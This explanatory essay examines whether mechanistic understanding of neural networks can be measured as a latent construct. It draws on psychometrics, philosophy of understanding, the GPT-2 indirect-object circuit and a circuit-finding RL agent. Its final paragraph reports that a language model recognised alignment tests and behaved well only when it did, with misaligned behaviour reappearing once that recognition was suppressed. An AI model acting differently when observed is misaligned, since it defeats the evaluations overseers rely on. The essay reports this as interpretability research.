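# Whether mechanistic understanding of a neural network can be measured as a latent construct

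## Mechanistic interpretability and the measurement of what cannot be observed directly

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that aims to explain what a neural network does by studying its insides. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying the network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can follow. The goal is what researchers call mechanistic understanding, which means understanding how a network's internal parts and their interactions produce its behaviour.

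Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer that someone understands a network from that person's success at some task, such as predicting what the network will do on a new input. Psychologists have long inferred attributes like intelligence or reading ability from test scores, and they have worked out in some detail how such inferences can go wrong. Whether their methods carry over to mechanistic understanding is an open question.

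### Explaining a network by its parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training determines the network's weights, and each input then produces its own set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with the model's files can read all these numbers, but there are a great many of them and they are unlabeled.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position.

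The best-known worked example concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined one narrow behaviour in this model, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts of this form, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

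To explain how, they proposed a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The other classes help to detect the repetition, make the right answer less likely, or take over from name movers that have stopped working.

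The evidence for these roles comes mostly from interventions. In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. In patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces some of its activations with those from another. Path patching limits the replacement to particular routes between components. Wang and colleagues started at the output, found three heads whose direct route to the logits mattered most for the right answer, then worked backwards to the heads that fed into them.

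Two other techniques recur in the literature. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to read some property off the activations, such as whether a name has already appeared. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the network's behaviour. Steering does intervene on the network, but it also supports weaker conclusions than it may suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that finding a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests does not mean that this direction is the only or the complete way in which the model represents refusal.

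Heads are also rather coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is most active and try to name the concept it stands for. According to Barez and colleagues, many of the features extracted this way may be illusory or play no causal part in the computation.

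Researchers usually judge an explanation of this kind by its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation, or the network reduced to the explained parts, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, the average margin between the two names fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. But when they ablated all the name-mover heads in the full model, the margin dropped by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over the job. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still leave out the network's backup components.

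For this reason, they added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when heads were removed at random or a class at a time. But a search for the most damaging choices found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin. A naive circuit, which omitted the backup heads and those that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the fuller circuit did, although simple knockouts readily showed that it was incomplete. Ranking the two explanations by faithfulness alone would therefore have put the poorer one first.

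Although GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the example because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and published work on the mechanism is available for comparison.

### Scores and what lies behind them

A teacher can't observe a child's reading ability directly, but she can see that the child correctly answers 14 out of 20 questions about a passage. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, reading ability is a construct, a theoretical attribute inferred from evidence, and the test score is an indicator of it. The score can misrepresent the ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) distinguishes errors specific to a question, such as confusing wording, from errors specific to the occasion, such as a tired respondent.

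The simplest model of the relation fits on one line:

x = λf + e

Here x is the child's score minus the average score. The latent variable f is unobserved and represents reading ability in the model. The loading λ is how many points the score rises for each unit of f, and e is everything else that affects the score. Kearns gives the general version, in which x is a list of scores on many tests, f is a shorter list of constructs, and a table of loadings replaces λ.

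Suppose that e is unrelated to f. The variance of the scores, which is a measure of how widely they spread, then splits in two:

Var(x) = λ²Var(f) + Var(e)

If f has variance 1, λ is 8 points and e has variance 36, the scores have variance 64 + 36 = 100, and differences in reading ability account for 64 per cent of that variance.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not measurement error. If e consisted entirely of measurement error, such as tiredness and lucky guesses, the reliability of this test would be 0.64. But suppose that half the variance of e arises because every passage is about football. Children who follow football get the same advantage each time they sit the test, so that half is stable and reliability is 0.82. Reading ability still accounts for only 0.64 of the variance in scores, and the additional 0.18 comes from familiarity with football.

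*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, describes construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. What this requires is disputed. Operationalists hold that the test itself defines the construct, realists hold that an attribute must exist and cause the scores, and several accounts lie between them.

Whichever account of latent constructs is right, a single measure does not help much. If we know only that scores on a reading test have a variance of 100, we can't tell whether reading ability contributes 64 of it or 10. Psychometricians therefore use several indicators. Two reading tests should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with an arithmetic test (discriminant validity). If all the tests agree equally well, they are evidence of something general, perhaps skill at taking tests, and there is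 little reason to call it reading ability.

Researchers can find a clear common factor and still misidentify what it measures. Kearns examined models of this type fitted to language models' benchmark scores and found that the dominant factor seemed largely to track model size. Those constructs were the models' capabilities, not anyone's understanding of how the models work, but studies of interpretability tools run the same risk. Such a study could find a strong common factor that reflects how much computing power each team had.

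### From a proxy task to a measurement

In interpretability, a proxy task is a measurable task on which researchers take success as evidence of understanding. Wang and colleagues tried one. Their circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 Small predicted the wrong name over the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead.

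This is a nice result, and the control makes it hard to attribute to the extra length. What the result shows about understanding is less clear. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they themselves did not fully understand the mechanism behind the prompts.

Showing that an explanation is useful takes rather little. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

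utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If the difference is positive in a fair experiment, the explanation helped those people with those predictions, and this conclusion doesn't require a latent variable. But a person who knows only that GPT-2 Small tends to make mistakes when both names occur twice would also be better than someone who had been told nothing at predicting which of two batches of prompts will cause more errors. Her explanation would have positive utility without mentioning any internal part of the model.

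Understanding can be measured only if its bearers, which may be people, groups, methods, explanations or automated agents, differ in some attribute f, and their scores on the proxy task differ because of it. A single team's success cannot establish this, since one bearer with one score gives no variation from which to estimate a loading. The attribute must also be understanding of the mechanism, not something else that helps with the task. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) sets this condition for measuring social concepts from text, where variation in the proxy has to be attributable to the construct and not to surface regularities such as topic, style or length.

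In interpretability, memory is an obvious rival explanation for a correct answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit. The answer gives the name movers and S-inhibition heads roughly the right roles and lists "canonical" heads from published work. GPT-5 credits that work to the company Anthropic, but Wang and colleagues, who published it, were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A grader who compares such an answer with the published circuit cannot tell from the match alone whether an agent worked out the mechanism or remembered it.

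Researchers disagree about how much of this matters. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises a pragmatic criterion that Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this criterion, researchers choose proxy tasks on which success would enable progress towards the ultimate goal, and judge progress by behaviour on those tasks, giving no weight to internal metrics such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations. *Causality is Key* replies that success on the proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the goal. This requires identifiability, meaning that the evidence must single out one of the candidate explanations. The reply seems right about anyone who wants to reason from the proxy to new situations. It has less force against researchers who claim only that a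 tool worked on the task at hand, but they are not claiming to measure understanding.

The demand can be made more exact. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats construct validity as a matter of whether a causal question stays the same when a proxy replaces one of its terms. For a proxy treatment a′ in place of the intended treatment a, the condition is

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ)

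where τ is the causal effect on the outcome y and ψ is the recipe for building the model. A proxy can stand in for the outcome too, and that is the case that matters here. Suppose that giving engineers an SAE raises their scores at finding faults in a network. For those scores to stand in for understanding in this sense, the SAE would have to have the same effect on the engineers' understanding as it has on the scores. That comparison presupposes that understanding has a value of its own, apart from the score, and it is not obvious that it does.

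There are three hypotheses about whether mechanistic understanding of a neural network can be measured as a latent construct. The first is that it is a single trait, and that having more of it raises scores on every well-made test of it. The second is that it is a family of distinct abilities, such as predicting a network's behaviour, locating a mechanism and repairing a fault, and that it is possible to be strong in one and weak in another. The third is that neither the phrase "mechanistic understanding" nor the available evidence identifies a definite quantity for a test to measure.

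## What mechanistic understanding is and who or what can have it

All three hypotheses assume that "mechanistic understanding" refers to something that somebody can have. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and a person may understand a network on one account but not on another. Who or what can have understanding is a separate question, and the statistics of any test depend on the answer.

### Knowing an explanation and being able to use it

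Understanding is usually harder to acquire than knowledge of a single fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the objects of understanding are plausibly connections, such as how one thing depends on another. Someone who has noticed that GPT-2 Small answers "Mary" knows a fact about the model. To understand why it gives that answer, she would have to see how the name-mover heads depend on the S-inhibition heads, and what would change if either were different.

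Many philosophers describe this state as grasping an explanation. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that to understand a phenomenon, a person must grasp a correct explanation of it as well as possess one. In his account, a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. On this view, a student who can define "name-mover head" but cannot pick one out from its attention pattern has only a weak grasp of any explanation that mentions name movers.

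Kareem Khalifa and Christoph Kelp tie understanding more closely to knowledge. For Khalifa, a person understands why something happens by knowing a correct explanation of it. Her understanding improves as the explanation becomes more complete, and as her grasp of it comes to resemble the knowledge scientists gain by testing rival explanations. He accepts that this involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they weigh one hypothesis against another. Kelp defines ideal understanding as complete and perfectly connected knowledge of a subject, and holds that people understand the subject more the closer they come to that ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers this kind of view under the heading "Understanding as Well-Connected Knowledge".

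Both accounts require the explanation to be true, or nearly true, because nobody can know a false explanation. Both also allow understanding to come in degrees. A researcher who knows only about the name movers understands a little of how GPT-2 Small picks the name, and understands more after learning about the backup heads.

Henk de Regt treats understanding as dependent on skill. In his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The theory has to be consistent and fit the observations, but it need not be true. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity to understand the tides, although it is strictly speaking false. Skill comes in degrees and depends on both the person and the theory, so a theory that one physicist uses easily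 may be opaque to another.

Other philosophers who stress ability hold similar views but give theories a smaller role. Their usual example is a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills lists the abilities she thinks understanding requires.

Every published circuit is a simplification, so whether understanding requires truth seems important for interpretability. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 Small reproduces most of the behaviour but fails their hardest completeness tests, so it is false as a full description of the mechanism. If understanding required exact truth, nobody would understand even this small example. An approximate standard avoids that result, but Khalifa and de Regt may still disagree about an explanation that predicts well and gets the internal steps wrong.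 In astronomy they can disagree widely, because many causes can't be observed. In a neural network every intermediate number can be inspected, so an explanation with the wrong steps conflicts with observations that anyone can make, and de Regt has grounds to reject it too.

The accounts divide differently over luck. Suppose a team's code contains two bugs that happen to cancel out, and the team publishes the right circuit. Jonathan Kvanvig allows that people can understand something through this kind of luck, provided their view fits the evidence they have. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge. A careful team with the same circuit would make the same predictions, so no test of those predictions could settle the dispute, and a psychometrician can reasonably set it aside.

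Anyone measuring understanding has to account for its degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* distinguishes outright claims, such as "she understands the circuit", from comparative ones, such as "she understands it better than he does". It defends an account on which a person must first be committed to a theory of the subject. How well she then understands the subject depends on how well she can use the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. A person may do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, one researcher may reason quickly and flexibly with a crude picture of a circuit, while another has an accurate picture that she can hardly use. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give accuracy relative to skill.

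### Explanations of a neural network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability "the strange science" because researchers can read and change every number in a neural network, yet usually do not know what algorithm it runs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network which generalises to new inputs contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations that lead from input to output. They call the idealised version of this the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This is more demanding than the faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured, which compares outputs. For example, an explanation might say that GPT-2 Small counts how often each name occurs and picks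 the less frequent one. This would give the right answer on all the standard prompts, but no head in the published circuit holds a count, so the explanation would fail at the intermediate steps.

Explanatory faithfulness gives an explanation something definite to be correct about. But a good explanation needs more than faithfulness, because a copy of the network would be perfectly faithful and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to compress what it describes. A zip file compresses data without making them easier to understand, so they add that the compression must aid understanding. This requirement is sensible, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend on a reader.

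They accept that consequence, and in their view the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what she wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less from an explanation than someone who has to guarantee the model's behaviour. They quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Two research groups could therefore agree on every fact about a network and its proposed explanation and still rate the explanation differently, without either being wrong.

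### The feeling of understanding

People's own reports of how well they understand a network are easy to collect but may be unreliable. De Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Grimm holds that understanding is not transparent to the person who has it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002.

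*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, in which each step had to cause the next. Next, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

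Participants rated their understanding higher before they wrote their explanations than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. If participants had merely been boastful, or had lowered any rating when asked twice, their ratings should have dropped equally in every domain. Keil (2003) likewise says that people judge their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately than their explanatory understanding. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

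One possible cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that someone who knows how to operate a device may mistake this for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The English question "How does this work?" covers both. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who knows what S-inhibition heads are for, which is to suppress the repeated name, might wrongly feel that she knows how they do it.

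A drop in average ratings does not by itself make self-ratings useless, because they would still rank people correctly if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. But the size of the illusion varies between people, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* links it to individual differences in memory performance. A high self-rating may therefore reflect either good understanding or a large illusion, and subtracting a constant from every rating would not distinguish the two.

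These experiments concerned household objects, but there is little reason to expect interpretability researchers to judge their own understanding more accurately, since other psychologists have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that the illusion will grow as such sources become easier to use.

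### Who or what could have it

The accounts of understanding were written with individual people in mind, so they apply more clearly to a single researcher studying a network than to a research community. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, takes seriously the view that scientists' explanatory understanding may be nearly as full of gaps as laypeople's, and attributes the success of science to how scientists leverage understanding. In a large interpretability team, one member may know the attention heads, another the statistics of patching, and a third the training data. Together they could answer questions that none of them could answer alone. It is disputed whether such a team understands the network or only contains people who understand parts of it. A tester can still score the team, as long as she doesn't treat the result as any member's score.

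A written explanation can help people understand a network, but it has no understanding of its own, just as a map of Manhattan helps people understand how the streets are laid out without understanding them itself. The philosopher John Greco calls the representation the vehicle of understanding and distinguishes it from the object, which is the thing understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations vehicles for understanding. Researchers can score a published circuit for accuracy or for how much it helps its readers, but neither score measures understanding in the circuit itself.

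Methods are one step further from understanding than explanations are, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a circuit-finding algorithm produces explanations that people can then use to understand a network. When a paper reports that one SAE beats another, it should make clear whether it is comparing the explanations the SAEs produce or the people who use the SAEs.

An automated agent that only outputs a circuit is a method. But an agent could also have understanding, since the ability accounts don't require the understander to be human. An agent that proposed a role for each attention head, predicted the effect of a new intervention, and revised its proposal when the prediction failed would be doing much of what de Regt asks of scientists.

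### Three difficult cases

The first case is a student who has memorised the paper on the indirect-object circuit. She can recite the 26 heads and their seven classes, but she has never worked with a transformer. (GPT-5's recital of the same circuit, quoted earlier, raises a similar problem.) If she believes the paper on good authority, on Khalifa's account she knows a roughly correct explanation and has at least a little understanding. Some philosophers agree that testimony can pass on a low degree of understanding. Others point out that someone who has learned only that the moon causes the tides would still ask how, because she knows the cause without grasping its connection to the effect. De Regt would not credit the student with any understanding until she could draw consequences from what she recites.

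This dispute matters less for measurement than it seems, because both sides rank her below a researcher who can use the same explanation, and differ only over whether her score should be low or zero. The practical difficulty is writing a question that distinguishes her from the researcher. Asking what happens when the right name occurs twice would not do this, because the answer is in the paper. A question about a sentence with three names, two of them repeated, would be better if its answer appeared nowhere in what she had read.

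The opposite problem arises with a correct explanation that nobody can read. Suppose a program produces a ten-million-line derivation of a network's outputs in which every intermediate step matches the activations, and another program checks it. Engineers would know that a correct explanation exists, but they would not know the explanation itself. The accounts rarely agree, but on all of them the engineers would not understand the network through this derivation. On Khalifa's and Kelp's accounts, this is because they do not know the explanation; on Strevens's, because they do not grasp it; and on de Regt's, because it is unintelligible to them.

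A team could therefore improve the faithfulness of its explanations for years without any person understanding the network better. How often this will happen depends partly on whether humans can learn the concepts that networks use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people have not yet learned from "alien concepts", which a machine uses and no human could grasp. They conjecture that little of importance in a network's behaviour depends on alien concepts, but acknowledge that they give no argument for this. An alternative is to define understanding without reference to a human reader, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, does in its notion of full understanding.

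In the third case, which is real, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 Small. The agent works on a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another's input. The full graph has about 32,000 edges. EAP-IG, an existing method that estimates the importance of each edge from gradients, first narrows them down to 3,000. At each step, the agent can then remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove every remaining edge leading out of one component, or stop.

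After each step, the system patches the removed edges with activations from a prompt that does not elicit the behaviour, and measures faithfulness as

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the reduced network's predictions differ from those of the full one, and KL_cut is its value when every edge is gone. An exact match therefore has f = 1 and an empty circuit has f = 0. The reward for each step is the change in

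Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is the number at the start, τ is the target for faithfulness, and w and λ are fixed weights. The first term rises as the circuit shrinks. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target, and λ is large enough that the agent rarely gains by crossing it.

Khadka trained a single agent on twelve behaviours, which were four versions each of indirect object identification, a comparison of years, and the completion of function documentation. He then froze the agent's weights and tested it on seven new behaviours. The circuits it found had a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and 0.826 for a simple syllogism. In the six cases where earlier researchers had identified the components responsible, the circuits contained 42 of the 44. This overlap is weaker evidence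 than it looks, because each circuit had between 480 and 1,175 edges and GPT-2 Small has only 156 heads and multi-layer perceptrons to include. The controls are more persuasive, because removing a circuit from the full network destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size had almost no faithfulness.

The agent had learned something general about pruning. Khadka briefly trained it further on each new behaviour and compared it with agents trained from scratch. Those agents had more than twice as much training on the behaviour, but their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. The original agent also did more than follow the EAP-IG ranking it was given. A circuit of the same size built from the ranking alone would have left out 30 to 50 per cent of the edges the agent kept, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours Khadka checked.

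On the accounts of Khalifa, Kelp and de Regt, the agent does not understand anything about GPT-2 Small. For each edge it receives 16 numbers, which cover the edge's estimated importance, its layers and the types of component it joins. It also receives a few numbers about each component and about the circuit as a whole. None of these describes what a head computes, and Khadka states that the system automates the search for circuits, "not the interpretation of what each component computes". The agent has no explanation, which Khalifa and Kelp require for understanding, and it has no theory, which it would need in order to have the skill de Regt requires.

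The agent has a better chance of counting as understanding under a looser account based on ability. Stephen Grimm, in later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that to understand a structure a mind must be able to anticipate how changes in one part will change others. The agent chooses cuts that tend to leave the behaviour intact. But this ability is narrow, because it concerns only how deletions affect a single number, which the system reports after every cut. The agent also makes many attempts at each behaviour, using about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 Small, and keeps the most faithful result. It seems better to call the agent a good search procedure.

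A human researcher who found the same circuits by hand would probably have needed hypotheses about what the heads do, so her success would be some evidence that she understood them. The agent's success is not evidence that it understood them, although its score could be the same. A proxy task that measures understanding in one kind of person or system may therefore fail to measure it in another.

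### Why the bearer matters for measurement

A latent variable needs a population over which it varies. That population is researchers in the claim "researcher A understands more than researcher B" and SAEs in the claim "SAE A beats SAE B". A study can measure either variable well and the other badly.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, makes this exact. Classical reliability divides the variance of a score into a stable part and error, and generalizability theory further divides the error by source.

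Suppose that ten researchers each use four SAEs to predict a network's behaviour, which gives 40 scores. All the numbers in this example and the next are invented. Differences between researchers contribute a variance of 30, differences between SAEs contribute 2, and everything else contributes 18, including the fact that some researchers work better with some SAEs. A researcher's average is over four scores, so the share of the variance in those averages that reflects stable differences between researchers is

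30 / (30 + 18/4) = 0.87

An SAE's average is over ten scores, and the corresponding share is

2 / (2 + 18/10) = 0.53

The same 40 scores are good for ranking the researchers but poor for ranking the SAEs. If the first two variances were swapped, the study would compare SAEs well (0.94) and researchers poorly (0.31).

A fuller design also varies the network and the task. If every bearer attempts every task on every network, one score is a sum of parts:

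score = overall mean + bearer + network + task + bearer×network + bearer×task + network×task + residual

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. A bearer×task effect, for instance, is how much better or worse a bearer does on one task than her general level and the difficulty of the task would suggest. The parts might have these variances:

| Part of the score | What it reflects | Invented variance |
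|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Some bearers do better overall | 20 |
| Network | Some networks are easier to explain | 10 |
| Task | Some tasks are easier | 20 |
| Bearer × network | Bearers differ in which networks suit them | 10 |
| Bearer × task | Bearers differ in which tasks suit them | 20 |
| Network × task | Some tasks are easier on some networks | 5 |
| Residual | Everything else, including chance | 15 |

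The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in bearers' average scores that would carry over to other networks and tasks of the same kinds. With N networks and T tasks, and σ² for a variance, it is

G = σ²(bearer) / [σ²(bearer) + σ²(bearer×network)/N + σ²(bearer×task)/T + σ²(residual)/(N·T)]

The network and task variances do not appear, because an easy task raises everyone's score alike and leaves the ranking unchanged. One task on one network gives G = 20/65, or 0.31. Collecting twenty scores per bearer raises G, but how much depends on how the tester divides them between tasks and networks. Four tasks on each of five networks give 20/27.75, or 0.72, while a single task on twenty networks gives only 0.48. A tester who uses only one task can't get above 0.5, however many networks she adds, because her scores always include how well that task happens to suit each bearer.

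This coefficient suits comparative claims. Absolute claims, such as that a team understands a network well enough to certify it because it scored over 80 per cent, also depend on how easy the tasks were. For these claims, the denominator must also include the network and task variances and their interaction, divided by the numbers of networks and tasks in the same way. With four tasks and five networks, the denominator rises to 35 and the coefficient falls to 0.57, so data that are good enough to rank teams may not be good enough to show that any of them understands a network.

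Interpretability researchers often test their methods on a single network. In the invented example, a tester who used twenty tasks on one network could not use her data to separate a bearer's general advantage from an advantage specific to that network. She would count both as stable and calculate a coefficient of 30/31.75, or 0.94. The true coefficient for comparisons meant to hold on other networks is 20/31.75, or 0.63.

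*MechRL* is a study of this kind, since Khadka ran every experiment on GPT-2 Small. Its results do show that methods interact with tasks. Khadka compared the sizes of circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, where smaller is better. For the pronoun behaviour, EAP-IG needed about 100 edges and the trained agent needed 390. For subject–verb agreement, the order was reversed, with EAP-IG needing 700 edges and the agent 440. A paper that reported only one of these behaviours would have missed the reversal. These experiments can't show whether the order would also change on another network.

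A high generalizability coefficient shows only that the people or systems tested differ consistently in their scores. If some of them have memorised papers on circuits, that could raise the coefficient, much as familiarity with football raised the reliability of the reading test. The tester must also decide which tasks count as tests of mechanistic understanding before she calculates the coefficient, and generalizability theory provides no method for deciding.

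## Operationalism: understanding defined by the task that tests it

Generalizability theory doesn't specify which tasks count as tests of mechanistic understanding, so the tester must decide. According to strict operationalists, she cannot choose wrongly, because the task she picks defines what she is measuring. Few philosophers or psychologists now accept strict operationalism, but weaker versions survive and may suit interpretability well.

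### Bridgman's thesis and two weaker versions

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge failed at such pressures, so he had to invent new ones, and he began to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. Einstein's special theory of relativity raised a similar worry for him. Physicists had long talked about distant events happening at the same time without specifying how to check, and Einstein supplied a procedure using light signals.

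In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Bridgman's main example, length. People measure a football pitch with a metre stick but infer the distance to the moon from the time light takes to travel there and back. For Bridgman, two operations strictly meant two concepts, which should have two names. He let physicists keep one name for practical convenience if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he did not take this agreement as proof that they measured one thing.

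By 1938, Bridgman had conceded that his statement about meaning was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Chang defends the weaker claim that a measuring procedure gives only part of a concept's meaning. For example, people also use the concept of length when they wonder whether a table will fit through a door, and a ruler whose readings repeatedly led them to the wrong answer would be a bad ruler.

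Other operationalists adopt an operation as a working definition for some purpose, without claiming that it captures any fixed share of the concept's meaning. The psychologist Edward Tolman treated hunger in his rats as the time since their last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads definitions of this kind as partial and temporary. Under Elina Vessonen's "respectful operationalism", researchers may define a psychological concept by a test if the test is useful and respects what people commonly mean by the word.

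Psychologists have mostly settled on these weaker versions. In 1935, Stanley Smith Stevens urged them to define every concept by public, repeatable operations. According to *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, most textbooks still tell students to give operational definitions, although few psychologists now think that the operations capture a concept's full meaning.

### The operationalist argument about interpretability

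A strict operationalist could argue about interpretability as follows:

1. A scientific term means only the operations by which researchers apply it.
2. Researchers apply the term "mechanistic understanding" by setting tasks, such as predicting the effect of an ablation or finding a planted fault.
3. So to say that someone understands a network mechanistically is to say that she succeeds at those tasks.
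4. So a carefully run test of those tasks measures mechanistic understanding, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures something else.

The operationalist conclusion is attractive because it would end several disputes at once. Khalifa and de Regt disagree about whether a student who has memorised a circuit understands it a little or not at all. A strict operationalist would settle the question by giving her the test and reporting her score. Numerical definitions of understanding have some of the same appeal.

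Researchers do not apply the term "understanding" on the basis of task results alone. If GPT-5 gives a roughly correct description of the indirect-object circuit, for instance, it may only be repeating the paper that reported the circuit. An operationalist can reply by adding a second test, such as the same task on a network that nobody has written about. This is a good idea, but her reason for adding it is that repeating an answer is different from understanding a network, and she didn't learn that from the original task.

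The argument also depends on the strict thesis about meaning. If operations give only part of a concept's meaning, success at the tasks is only part of what people mean by understanding and doesn't guarantee the rest. If the operation is a working definition, the third step stipulates that, in a given study, "understanding" means predicting the effects of ablations. That stipulation can't be false, but it can mislead readers who take the word in its ordinary sense, and it doesn't justify conclusions about understanding in that sense.

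### Whether the pragmatic programme is operationalist

The pragmatic criterion that Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed can look like operationalism. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to work it can check on today's models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the method. Researchers first choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently during testing. They then choose a proxy task they can attempt now and use it to judge whether they are making progress.

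The team's main example of going wrong is its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Reconstruction improved but remained imperfect, and nobody knew what that implied about how useful SAEs were. The team learned more from testing SAEs on a task. It expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

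The team is still not operationalist, because it uses tasks to track progress rather than to define understanding. It advises researchers to adjust or replace a proxy task that stops tracking the North Star. This advice makes no sense on the strict view, because a test that defines understanding cannot stop tracking it. The team also writes that a correct prediction is "evidence your understanding is real", and evidence for something is usually distinct from the thing itself.

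Google DeepMind's favourite case study supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind concludes that the tests had been measuring awareness of evaluation instead of alignment. It adds that the researchers succeeded with a "highly incomplete understanding" of the model. If this task were the test of understanding, then on the operationalist argument above, their success would itself be the understanding.

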